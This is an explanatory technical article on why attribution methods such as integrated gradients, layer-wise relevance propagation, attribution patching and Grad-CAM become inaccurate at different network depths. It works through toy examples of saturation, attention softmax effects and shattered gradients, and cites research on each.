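# Why attribution methods become unreliable at some network depths

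## What attribution methods compute and how a layer's score can be checked

An attribution method divides credit for a neural network's output among the parts of its input or the internal parts of the network. Researchers use the scores to see which region of a medical image led to a diagnosis, to debug models, and to find the parts of a language model that carry out a given task. The scores are estimates, and the same method can be accurate for one layer and badly wrong for another, depending on what the method computes and how much of the network lies between that layer and the output.

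### Layers, activations and gradients

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by weights learned in training, adds up the results and usually passes them through a simple nonlinear function. This is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The value that a layer or part of a layer computes on a given input is its activation. Early layers are near the input and late layers are near the output. The last layer produces logits, which are raw scores, one per class in an image classifier or one per possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

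The gradient of a logit with respect to an activation is the rate at which the logit changes when the activation changes by a tiny amount. If h₀ is the input and layer l computes h_l from h_(l−1), the chain rule of calculus gives the gradient of a logit F at the input as a product:

∂F/∂h₀ = (∂F/∂h_L) · J_L · J_(L−1) · … · J₁

Here J_l is the Jacobian of layer l, a table of how fast each of the layer's outputs changes with each of its inputs. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) write the same quantity as a sum over every path from input to output. Each path contributes the product of the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along it.

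Attribution research often uses two architectures. The first, the convolutional network, is the classic design for images. It slides small filters across the picture, so each activation has a channel (which filter produced it) and a position (where in the image). A researcher can score a whole channel by adding up the scores at its positions, or score a position across all channels.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps a running vector called the residual stream at each token position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how every layer adds to this vector twice. The layer's attention block adds first, using several heads that each gather information from the current and earlier positions. Its feed-forward block, or MLP, then works on each position separately. After the last layer,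 a normalisation step and one matrix multiplication turn the stream at the final position into logits. Because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, the layer's Jacobian has the form I + U, where I is the identity matrix, which passes the existing vector through unchanged, and U is the Jacobian of what the layer adds. Some of the signal at an early layer can therefore reach the output without going through any later block.

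### Attribution to the input and attribution to a component

Attribution can mean measuring how much each input feature (a pixel or a token) contributed to the output, or how much an internal component, such as an attention head or a channel, contributed. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that separate research communities developed the two using the same techniques: perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. The two are easy to confuse because they share formulas, but depth affects them differently.

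*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) splits a network at a chosen layer and writes it as F(x) = G(H(x)), where H is everything up to the cut and G is everything above it. A gradient score for a component at the cut takes the activation H(x) as given and uses only the Jacobians of G. In a 12-layer model, the gradient passes through ten layers to reach a component in layer 2, but only one to reach a component in layer 11. Attribution to the input always passes through both G and H, wherever the cut is. An accurate score at a late layer therefore doesn't establish which input tokens mattered, because H may have moved and combined their content.

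Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of a hidden unit as the share of the input attribution that flows through it. They compute it by using the chain rule to split the input gradient at that unit. The conductances in any one hidden layer add up to the same total, which is the output on the actual input minus the output on a reference input. Comparing a layer's sum with this total is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it doesn't limit errors in how the total is split among units, because too much credit for one unit can cancel too little for another.

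### The main methods on one linear network

A very small network is enough to show what each method does. Let it have two inputs, two hidden units and no nonlinear function:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂,  h₂ = x₁ − x₂,  F = 2h₁ − h₂

F multiplies out to x₁ + 3x₂. For the input x₁ = 4, x₂ = 1, the hidden activations are 5 and 3, and the output is 7.

The **gradient** measures sensitivity. Here it is (1, 3), so a small increase in x₂ raises the output three times as much as the same increase in x₁. **Gradient times input** multiplies each partial derivative by the input's value, xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ, and gives (4, 3), which ranks x₁ above x₂. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments, one that returns 1.05 times the money invested and one that returns 10 times. If an investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the final capital and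 the second only $10,000, although the second has a much larger gradient.

**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The average helps when the function has flattened out at x, so that the gradient there is zero. In the linear network the gradient is the same everywhere, so with a baseline of zero the scores are again (4, 3). Their sum, 7, equals F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

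**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts from the output score and hands it back one layer at a time. In the basic rule, each unit receives a share in proportion to what it put in:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times its weight into unit j

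h₁ contributes 10 to the output of 7 and h₂ contributes −3, so those are their relevances. Since h₁ = 4 + 1, its 10 splits into 8 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. Since h₂ = 4 − 1, its −3 splits into −4 for x₁ and +1 for x₂. The totals are again 4 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. Variants of LRP replace the sharing rule. The common ε-rule only adds a small number to the denominator to prevent division by zero.

**Activation patching** changes the network's computation directly. The researcher replaces one activation a with its value a + δ from a run on another input, lets the later layers recompute, and records the change in an output measure M:

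effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

On the input (1, 1), for example, h₁ is 2 instead of 5. Putting that 2 into the original run changes the output from 7 to 1, an effect of −6. **Attribution patching** estimates the same effect from a gradient, as ∇M · δ. The gradient of F with respect to h₁ is 2 and δ, the change in h₁, is −3, which also gives −6. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, define the error of attribution patching as the gap between the measured effect and this estimate, and trace most of it to curvature in the part of the network above the patched activation. A linear network has no curvature, so the gap is zero.

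Attribution patching is attractive because it takes far less compute than activation patching, which needs a separate run for every activation tested. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda estimates that this reduces compute about 30,000-fold when testing every attention head at each of 100 positions in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer language model.

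### Where the methods part ways

Ancona and colleagues prove that the agreement in the example holds for every linear model. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT (a related backward method) and the removal of single features all give the same scores on such a model if they share a zero baseline. With this baseline, the methods can therefore disagree only if the model is nonlinear, and some of them still agree on some nonlinear functions.

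Attribution methods can disagree even on a function as simple as min(x₁, x₂). At the input (1, 3), the output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns all of that output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. Single-feature removal gives each input a score of 1, because setting either to zero brings the output to zero, so the scores add up to twice the output. A method that averages over the orders in which the features can be switched on gives each a half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude more broadly that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that studies should report the baseline, path or sharing rule behind their scores.

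The backward methods are also closely related. Ancona and colleagues show that ε-LRP is gradient times input, except that where the chain rule uses the slope f′(z) of a nonlinear function, ε-LRP uses the ratio f(z)/z. DeepLIFT instead uses (f(z) − f(z̄))/(z − z̄), where z̄ is the value of z on the baseline input. For a ReLU, the ratio f(z)/z equals the slope, so ε-LRP and gradient times input are the same method in networks whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs. For a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, the slope and the ratio differ sharply. At z = 0.01 the slope is about 0.25 and the ratio is about 50, and a few such units can receive most of the relevance. The proof covers only networks that don't multiply activations together. Attention multiplies weights computed from the input by vectors computed from the input, so the result does not directly apply to transformers.

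### Checking a score against an intervention

The correct attributions for an ordinary trained network are unknown. If a heatmap highlights the background of a photograph, the method may be wrong, or the network may actually be relying on the background. Researchers therefore check attribution methods using real interventions, networks with known correct attributions, and networks with random weights.

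Much of the intervention work on language models uses one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, using GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In Nanda's version, the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer. The output measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name, which GPT-2 small preferred 99.3% of the time. Parts of the network that promote names in general raise both logits, so their effects cancel out and the measure does not capture how the model recognises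 that a name should come next.

To patch, a researcher stores the activations from the clean run and inserts one of them into the corrupted run. Researchers commonly rescale the result so that 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery of the clean one. If the difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted prompt, a patch that brings it to 0 scores 0.5. When Nanda patched the residual stream, patching at the second "John" restored the answer in early layers, and patching at the last token restored it in late ones. The change happened at layers 7 and 8, so even for a single prompt, a claim about which position matters must specify the layer.

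Activation patching, which Zhang and Wang call the gold standard, measures what the network does under a particular replacement, and a different replacement can give a different result. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt about a fact: adding random noise to the subject's embedding, and swapping the subject for a similar one. Noise produced a clear peak at feed-forward blocks around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, but the swap did not. Across settings, peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with the swap. On IOI, noise also made a head in the first layer look harmful, although earlier evidence had shown that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states that never occur in normal use, and that early layers are affected most because they receive the noised embeddings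 directly.

The choice of intervention can also favour one method over another. Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off single filters in an image network and compared the drop in the class score with several attribution scores. The drop had a correlation of 0.92 with gradient times activation and 0.79 with conductance, their own method. They discount the higher correlation because removing one filter at a time is close to taking a gradient. That is a fair point, but gradient times activation is still the better choice for someone who wants to predict the effect of single removals. Later layers may also compensate for a removal, so a small effect does not prove that the component was idle.

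### Checking a score against a known answer or random weights

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, wrote small networks by hand so that they knew what each one computed and could derive the correct score for each input. Six of the seven method variants they tested had zero error on a network that computes a weighted sum, and the other had an error of 0.005. On a network where some features cancel others, the errors ranged from 0.055 to 0.470. The correct scores still depend on a choice of baseline, because they come from setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero.

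Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such results may not carry over to ordinary networks. Integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on their handwritten cancelling network and 0.060 on networks trained to do the same job. They suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients drop to zero.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trained 86 transformers to follow a prescribed circuit (a set of components that together perform a task), so the correct answer is known. Training penalized a model whenever changing a part outside the circuit altered the output. The weights look much more natural than those from Tracr, an existing tool that compiles a program directly into a transformer but leaves most weights and activations at zero, unlike anything that training produces. The IOI model in *InterpBench* assigns each step of the algorithm to an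 entire layer, so it can test whether a method finds the right layer, but not the right head within it.

A check that takes less work is to replace a network's trained weights with random ones and see whether the explanation changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed doing this either cumulatively or one layer at a time. In the linear network above, changing the output weights from 2 and −1 to 1 and 1 turns F into 2x₁, so the scores should move from (4, 3) to (8, 0). A method that still returned (4, 3) could not be describing the network. Some methods fail this check, and passing it is necessary but not sufficient, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes. A formula that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would also pass. Randomising layer 5 tests whether an explanation depends on that layer's weights, not whether a score for an activation in that layer is accurate.

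## Saturation and gradients that vanish where an input has had its effect

A network's output can rise steeply as a feature grows and then level off, or saturate. The gradient at the feature's final value is then near zero, even though the feature produced the whole rise. Gradient-based scores are therefore too small for features and components that have already had their full effect.

### A flat stretch in one variable

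Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1. Only x has changed, so x should get a score of 1. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so gradient times input gives x a score of 0. Integrated gradients averages the slope between 0 and 2, which is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average of 0.5, multiplied by the distance of 2, gives the correct score of 1. Using the gradient at the baseline would not solve the problem, because the slope there is 1, which would predict a rise of 2 when x changes by 2.

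The gradient violates what Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity. If an input and its baseline differ in a single feature and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature must receive a nonzero score. Integrated gradients satisfies this rule because only the differing feature can receive a nonzero score, and completeness requires that score to equal the difference in outputs. DeepLIFT also gives 1 in this example, since it uses the slope between the two endpoints. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the chain rule does not hold for such slopes, so DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

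Saturation is common in trained networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) gradually brightened 30 ImageNet photographs from black while recording the output of GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier. The probability of the top class levelled off for every image, in most cases at about a fifth of full brightness. The logits levelled off too, so the final softmax explains only part of the saturation. The softmax contributes because the gradient of a probability p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. This is one reason to attribute the logit instead of the probability.

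GoogLeNet gave one photograph a probability of 0.994 for "reflex camera", but because of saturation, most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.997, so the prediction did not require them. The same paper reports a similar failure in a small language model that predicted "than" after "the shareholders claimed more". The gradient score for "more" was −0.0009, while integrated gradients gave it 0.66. The integrated gradients scores for the four words added up to 0.532, close to the predicted probability of 0.531.

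Even a well-trained network can saturate, and training may well be the cause. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the gradient for an important feature is large while the network is learning to use it, then shrinks once typical inputs lie far from the decision boundary. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, reports a result that fits this account. At the end of training, attribution patching scores were negatively correlated with the measured effects of patching. Smaller gradients alone would shrink the scores but not reverse their order. The main effect may have vanished from the gradient, leaving small remaining terms to determine the ranking.

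### Saturated attention

In a transformer, the attention softmax can saturate. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can read, which gives one score per position. The softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the positions' value vectors. With only two keys, the weight on the first is a sigmoid of the gap between the two scores, w = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), and its slope is w(1 − w).

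When the gap between the two positions' attention scores is 6, the weight is 0.9975 and the slope is about 0.0025. If a patch replaces the query and moves the gap to −6, the head attends almost entirely to the other position, but the gradient predicts hardly any change. If the gap instead moves to −6 from 0, where the sigmoid is steepest, the gradient overestimates the change threefold and predicts a weight of −1, which is impossible.

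| Starting gap | New gap | Slope at start | Estimated change in weight | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −6 | 0.0025 | −0.03 | −0.995 |
| 0 | −6 | 0.25 | −1.5 | −0.498 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.231 |

The size of the error therefore depends on where the patch starts and how far it goes. A patch that leaves the head on the same plateau causes little error, because the weight stays almost the same.

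Most attention weights are small. *LASER* (2024) reports that about 80% were below 0.001 while a 2.2-billion-parameter language model was being trained. The slope for a key with weight w is at most w, so the gradient is tiny for most keys, including any that would receive most of the head's attention after a patch. *When Attention Collapses* (2024) proves that the gradient with respect to all of a head's scores vanishes as the head concentrates on a single position, often the first token. Training encourages this concentration, according to *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026).

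### Recomputing the softmax before taking a gradient

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for the resulting errors in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test on the largest model, the clean prompt named Barcelona and asked for its country, and the other prompt named Beijing instead. They patched queries, keys, values and head outputs one at a time, ranked them by measured effect, and compared this ranking with the one from attribution patching. Attribution patching ranked many components with large effects very low. These false negatives were mostly queries and keys, and for many of them the patch had changed an attention weight substantially, as we would expect if saturation caused the errors.

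In attribution patching, false negatives are more serious than false positives. A researcher can patch the top-ranked components and discard any that turn out not to matter, but will never test an important component that was ranked near the bottom.

The correction in AtP*, their improved method, is to stop using a gradient for the softmax. It combines the new query with the clean keys, or the new key with the clean queries, and computes the resulting attention weights exactly. Only the part of the network above the weights gets a linear estimate:

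effect ≈ Σₖ (w′ₖ − wₖ) · ∂M/∂wₖ

Here wₖ is the clean weight on position k, w′ₖ is the recomputed weight, and M is the output measure. In the first row of the table, the method would use the true change of −0.995 instead of −0.03. The compute needed for a naive calculation for keys grows with the cube of the prompt length, but Kramár and colleagues found a version that grows with the square. Correcting every query and key in the model takes less compute than two forward passes. In the Barcelona test, the correction removed many of the false negatives and accounted for most of the improvement from AtP*, which also includes a separate treatment of effects that cancel out.

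The correction takes so little compute that there is little reason to leave it out when scoring queries and keys. But it repairs only the softmax that the query or key feeds directly. If a neuron in layer 3 has its effect through a saturated head in layer 8, the ordinary gradient still passes through that head's softmax.

### Two positions that carry the same content

A head's scores can also have vanishing gradients when no single weight is near 1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three positions with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. The head outputs 1. Removing the score of either of the first two positions moves its weight to the other, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing both scores moves all the weight to the third position, and the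 output drops to 0.

The derivative has the same property. If z is the output, s the weights, a the scores and gₖ = ∂z/∂sₖ, then

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

Each term is small if position k has little weight or if positions j and k affect the output equally. In the example, the gradient for the first score is 0.5 × (0.5 × 0 + 0 × 1) = 0, although the gradient for the first weight is 1. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They searched attention patterns that contained one of the most influential 1% of weights, and counted a case when all positions with more than 0.01 of the weight had nearly equal gₖ. Every input had such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

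Unlike in the Barcelona test, the gradient here matches the intervention, since patching either score alone has no effect. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that whether zero is the wrong answer depends on the question. Zero correctly describes the effect of changing one score, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know what the head relies on, or who is scoring an earlier component that would change both scores at once.

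Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), is designed to capture the joint effect. It leaves the forward pass unchanged. On the backward pass, it recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which halves the scores and flattens the weights. With scores of 4, 4 and 0, the third position's weight rises from 0.009 to 0.063. Because that position's value differs from the other two, the gradient for the first two scores more than triples. GIM also makes two changes outside the softmax. It treats the scaling factor in each normalisation step as a constant, and it halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if an input of 3 enters the product (4 × 3) × (5 × 3), setting it to zero changes the product by 180, but without the halving the input would get a score of 360.

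Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a benchmark for finding circuits. The standard gradient method for this task is edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores the connections between components; EAP-IG adds integrated gradients. One measure is higher for circuits that recover the model's performance with few connections. GIM averaged 2.13 on this measure, compared with 1.56 for the best version of EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. A second measure ignores the signs of the scores and rises with any departure from the full model's performance, so lower is better. GIM and EAP-IG tied at 0.07 on this measure, and EAP had 0.08. GIM's advantage may therefore lie mostly in telling helpful connections from harmful ones.

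The softmax change also contributes less than the other two. Edin and colleagues blanked out the tokens that GIM ranked highest and measured the average drop in the output. On yes-or-no questions with Gemma-2 2B, the drop was 0.59 for the full method, 0.53 without the softmax change, 0.37 without the frozen normalisation and 0.09 without the halving. On Llama-3.2 1B, the drops were 0.69, 0.68, 0.36 and 0.45, in the same order. Attention self-repair is frequent, but these tests don't show that it is a major source of error in token scores.

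### Why earlier components are more exposed

Each path's contribution to the gradient is a product of slopes, so one saturated unit nearly removes that contribution. Suppose a path has an independent 20% chance of meeting a saturated unit in each layer. A path that crosses ten layers is then blocked 89% of the time. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) makes the same point about training, where vanishing softmax gradients are a bigger problem in models that stack many attention layers.

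The residual stream keeps the gradient from vanishing entirely because part of the signal bypasses every block, but this can make the error harder to notice. Suppose an early component writes the value c into the stream and the output is c + 10w, where w is the attention weight a head gives to the first of two keys when that key's score exceeds the other's by c. At c = 6, the gradient is about 1.02, which shows no obvious sign of saturation. For a patch that changes c to −6, the gradient predicts an effect of −12.3, but the true effect is −21.95. The prediction includes the full effect of the direct path but almost none of the effect through the head.

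Nobody appears to have measured how much of the attribution error at each layer of a language model comes from saturation. The closest measurements leave the question open:

- In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan and colleagues compared GoogLeNet's internal activations on darkened and full-brightness images. The activations levelled off in every layer they plotted. In the deepest of these layers, the cosine distance to the final activation was below 0.01 once brightness passed 60%. This shows saturation between the input and a layer, which affects pixel scores. A score for a component in that layer depends on the part of the network above it.
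- Edin and colleagues compared four methods layer by layer in three language models. GIM was clearly best in early layers, while EAP-IG was slightly ahead in middle and late ones. Since GIM changes three things at once, its early lead cannot be credited to the softmax. All the methods scored worse in the top layers, but Edin and colleagues warn that the range of possible scores may itself vary between layers.
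- *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that removing layer normalisation from GPT-2 small hardly changed the error of attribution patching at any layer, which points to other nonlinear parts without identifying the softmax in particular.

The chain-rule argument is sound and gives good reason to expect more saturation errors in early components than in later ones. The size of this difference in practice is still unknown.

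### What path methods fix, and what they depend on

Integrated gradients can handle both the ReLU and the saturated head. As the gap moves in a straight line from 6 to −6, the slopes at five evenly spaced points (4.8, 2.4, 0, −2.4 and −4.8) average 0.0837. Multiplying this average by the change in the gap, −12, gives an estimated change in weight of −1.005, compared with a true value of −0.995. Any method that averages gradients along a route from baseline to input is called a path method, and the straight line is the simplest route.

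The result depends on the baseline. In the ReLU example, a baseline of 1.5 would give x an attribution of 0, because 1.5 and 2 are on the same plateau. That is correct for those two values, but a reader who doesn't know the baseline could conclude that x never matters. With a black image as the baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of 0, however the network uses it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a near-zero output and contains no signal. The first condition isn't enough because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and attributions measured from that baseline would reflect the alteration. Patching experiments avoid some of this difficulty because the second prompt supplies the baseline and defines the comparison.

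Points along the path may also be unlike the training data. A photograph at half brightness is still a photograph, but a vector halfway between the embeddings of "Barcelona" and "Beijing" is not the embedding of any word. Sundararajan and colleagues had this problem with a chemistry model, where intermediate inputs describe molecules with fractions of a bond. They argued that such inputs are acceptable because the network's operations work on continuous numbers. The network can therefore process these inputs, but its behaviour on them may not be relevant to real molecules.

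Compute is another constraint. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 gradient evaluations to approximate the integral to within 5% for most networks, and 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Inside a transformer, using a separate path for each attention head multiplies the compute by the number of heads, because every step takes one backward pass per head, according to *When Attribution Patching Lies*. Moving all the heads along the path together takes much less compute, but each head's gradient then comes from a network in which the other heads have changed too.

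Finally, a straight path can spend most of its length on a plateau. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) split the path at the point where the logit had made 90% of its rise. In Inception-v3, an image classifier, this point was on average 28% of the way along. The rest of the path accounted for only 10% of the rise, yet its scores were about 2.5 times as large in overall magnitude as those from the first part. This can happen because the output can stay flat even when some partial derivatives aren't zero. If two pixels change equally and have derivatives of 3 and −3, the output doesn't change, but each pixel still gets a score. Checking completeness doesn't reveal the problem, because the two scores cancel in the sum.

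Miglani and colleagues found that the scores from the plateau were noisier and ranked pixels less accurately. A measure that compares removing the top-ranked pixels with removing the bottom-ranked ones gave 0.284 for the steep part of the path, 0.249 for the whole path and 0.157 for the plateau. They suggest plotting the output along the path and, if it levels off early, comparing the scores from the whole path with those from the steep part only. This is easy and worth doing routinely. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives a similar diagnosis and concentrates the calculation where the logit changes fastest.

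### Choosing a path that avoids the plateau

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) replace the straight path with a curved one. When they ran EAP-IG with five steps on an IOI connection in GPT-2 small, they found gradients close to zero in the first and last fifths of the straight path. Their method starts at the clean activation. At each step, it moves a fixed distance in the direction that would most quickly bring the model's output closer to its output on the corrupted prompt. It then averages the gradients at the points it has visited.

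Zhang and colleagues tested the scores by keeping the highest-ranked 2.5% of connections, giving all the others their values from the corrupted prompt, and measuring how much of the model's original performance remained. In Greater-Than, the second task in the table, the model has to complete a span of years with a later year.

| Method | IOI performance kept | IOI time | Greater-Than performance kept | Greater-Than time |
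|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

The gain on IOI is large, but the method takes almost five times as long as EAP-IG, and Greater-Than left little room for improvement. When Zhang and colleagues kept 1% of the connections or fewer, EAP preserved none of the performance on IOI, partly because it selected heads without selecting any connection into them, and the procedure then deleted those heads. The difference between the methods at small circuit sizes is therefore partly due to this deletion and partly due to the quality of the scores.

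EAP-GP also no longer guarantees completeness, because it multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference between the two activations even though the path it followed was curved. In some cases, using more than five steps made the circuits worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the path starts to oscillate near the corrupted activation, where gradient directions are unstable. Users have to tune the number of steps in EAP-GP because it changes the path itself, whereas in ordinary integrated gradients extra steps only bring the sum closer to a fixed integral.

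The idea of a path that follows the gradient comes from image attribution. *IG2* (2024) has a toy example in which the straight path gives one of two features a score of zero, while the gradient-following path gives it a nonzero score. But the example also changes the baseline, so it does not isolate the benefit of the path.

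## Noisy gradients and coarse maps in image networks

Gradients in a deep image network can be unreliable even without saturation. A pixel's gradient may change sharply between two photographs that look identical, and this noise tends to grow with the number of layers the gradient passes through. Heatmaps from late layers are less noisy but coarser, because a late layer divides the image into only a few dozen large cells.

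### How gradients lose their correlation with depth

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this noise in networks simple enough to plot. Each network had one input, one output, random weights and 200 ReLUs in every hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

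Gradients are noisy because different inputs activate different ReLUs. The gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every ReLU along it is active. Suppose each input activates half the units in a layer, and any two inputs have a quarter of the units active in common. Then half of the units that are active for the first input are also active for the second, so a path through L layers that is active for the first input is also active for the second with probability (1/2)^L. Different paths are uncorrelated when the weights are random, so only the shared paths make the two gradients similar, and the correlation between the gradients is also (1/2)^L. L is the number of layers between a unit and the output, so early units have the noisiest gradients.

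Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decay of the correlation between the gradients at two inputs, because both inputs always share the route that skips the layer. Each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by 1 + 1 = 2 and the covariance between the two gradients by 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, so the correlation after L layers is (3/4)^L. After ten layers, the correlation is 0.001 in the plain network and 0.056 in the one with skip connections.

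The decay is much slower if the network also uses batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread. The correlation then falls roughly as 1/(β√L), where L is the number of layers and β is a factor that multiplies what each layer adds. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.1 with β = 1 and 0.7 with β = 0.1, whereas a plain network of that depth has practically none.

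These rates apply to pairs of inputs whose active units overlap no more than they would by chance. Nearby inputs share more active units, so their gradients stay similar through more layers. If two inputs shared 95% of their active units in every layer of a plain network, counting paths in the same way would give a gradient correlation of 0.86 after three layers and 0.29 after 24.

The proofs also assume random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. Some of the noise still remains in trained networks. In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with added noise too faint for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel fluctuated strongly. They did not measure how the fluctuation varied between layers. *Relevance-CAM*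 (2021) attributes noisy heatmaps at intermediate layers to shattered gradients and replaces the gradients with LRP scores.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov and colleagues proposed averaging the gradient over n copies of the image, each with different random noise:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇F(x + εᵢ), with each εᵢ drawn from a Gaussian distribution

Suppose a pixel's gradient averages 0.2 in the neighbourhood of an image but fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1. A single gradient then has the wrong sign 42% of the time. The average of 50 independent gradients has a standard deviation of 0.14 and the wrong sign only 8% of the time. Low correlation between nearby gradients makes a single one unreliable, but it also allows their errors to cancel when averaged.

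Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the image's value range worked well, and that the maps changed little beyond 50 samples. They inspected 200 images and judged the averaged maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients. But they had no correct maps to compare with, and they call their explanation a conjecture.

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) prove in *DAVE* that averaging a map over Gaussian noise is the same as blurring it across the space of inputs, which removes rapid variation. SmoothGrad therefore describes how a blurred version of the network responds, and it could miss a fine detail that the real network uses. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) points out that SmoothGrad also inherits the underlying method's sensitivity to changes in how the input is represented. Saturation can also persist, because a gradient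 that is zero across a whole plateau still averages to zero unless the noise is large enough to leave the plateau.

### Why Grad-CAM works at the last layer

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a popular alternative that scores positions in the final convolutional layer instead of pixels. Let Aᵏₚ be the activation of channel k at position p, and let Z be the number of positions. Grad-CAM first averages each channel's gradient over all positions, then uses the averages to weight the channels:

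αₖ = (1/Z) · Σₚ ∂F/∂Aᵏₚ,  mapₚ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aᵏₚ)

Many convolutional classifiers end with global average pooling, which replaces each channel by its average over positions, followed by a linear layer. The logit is then

F = b + Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) · Σₚ Aᵏₚ

The gradient with respect to Aᵏₚ is wₖ/Z at every position, so Grad-CAM loses no information by averaging over positions, and αₖ = wₖ/Z. The product αₖ · Aᵏₚ is exactly what channel k at position p contributed to the logit, and the map sums to F − b before the final ReLU. Gradient times activation gives the same result.

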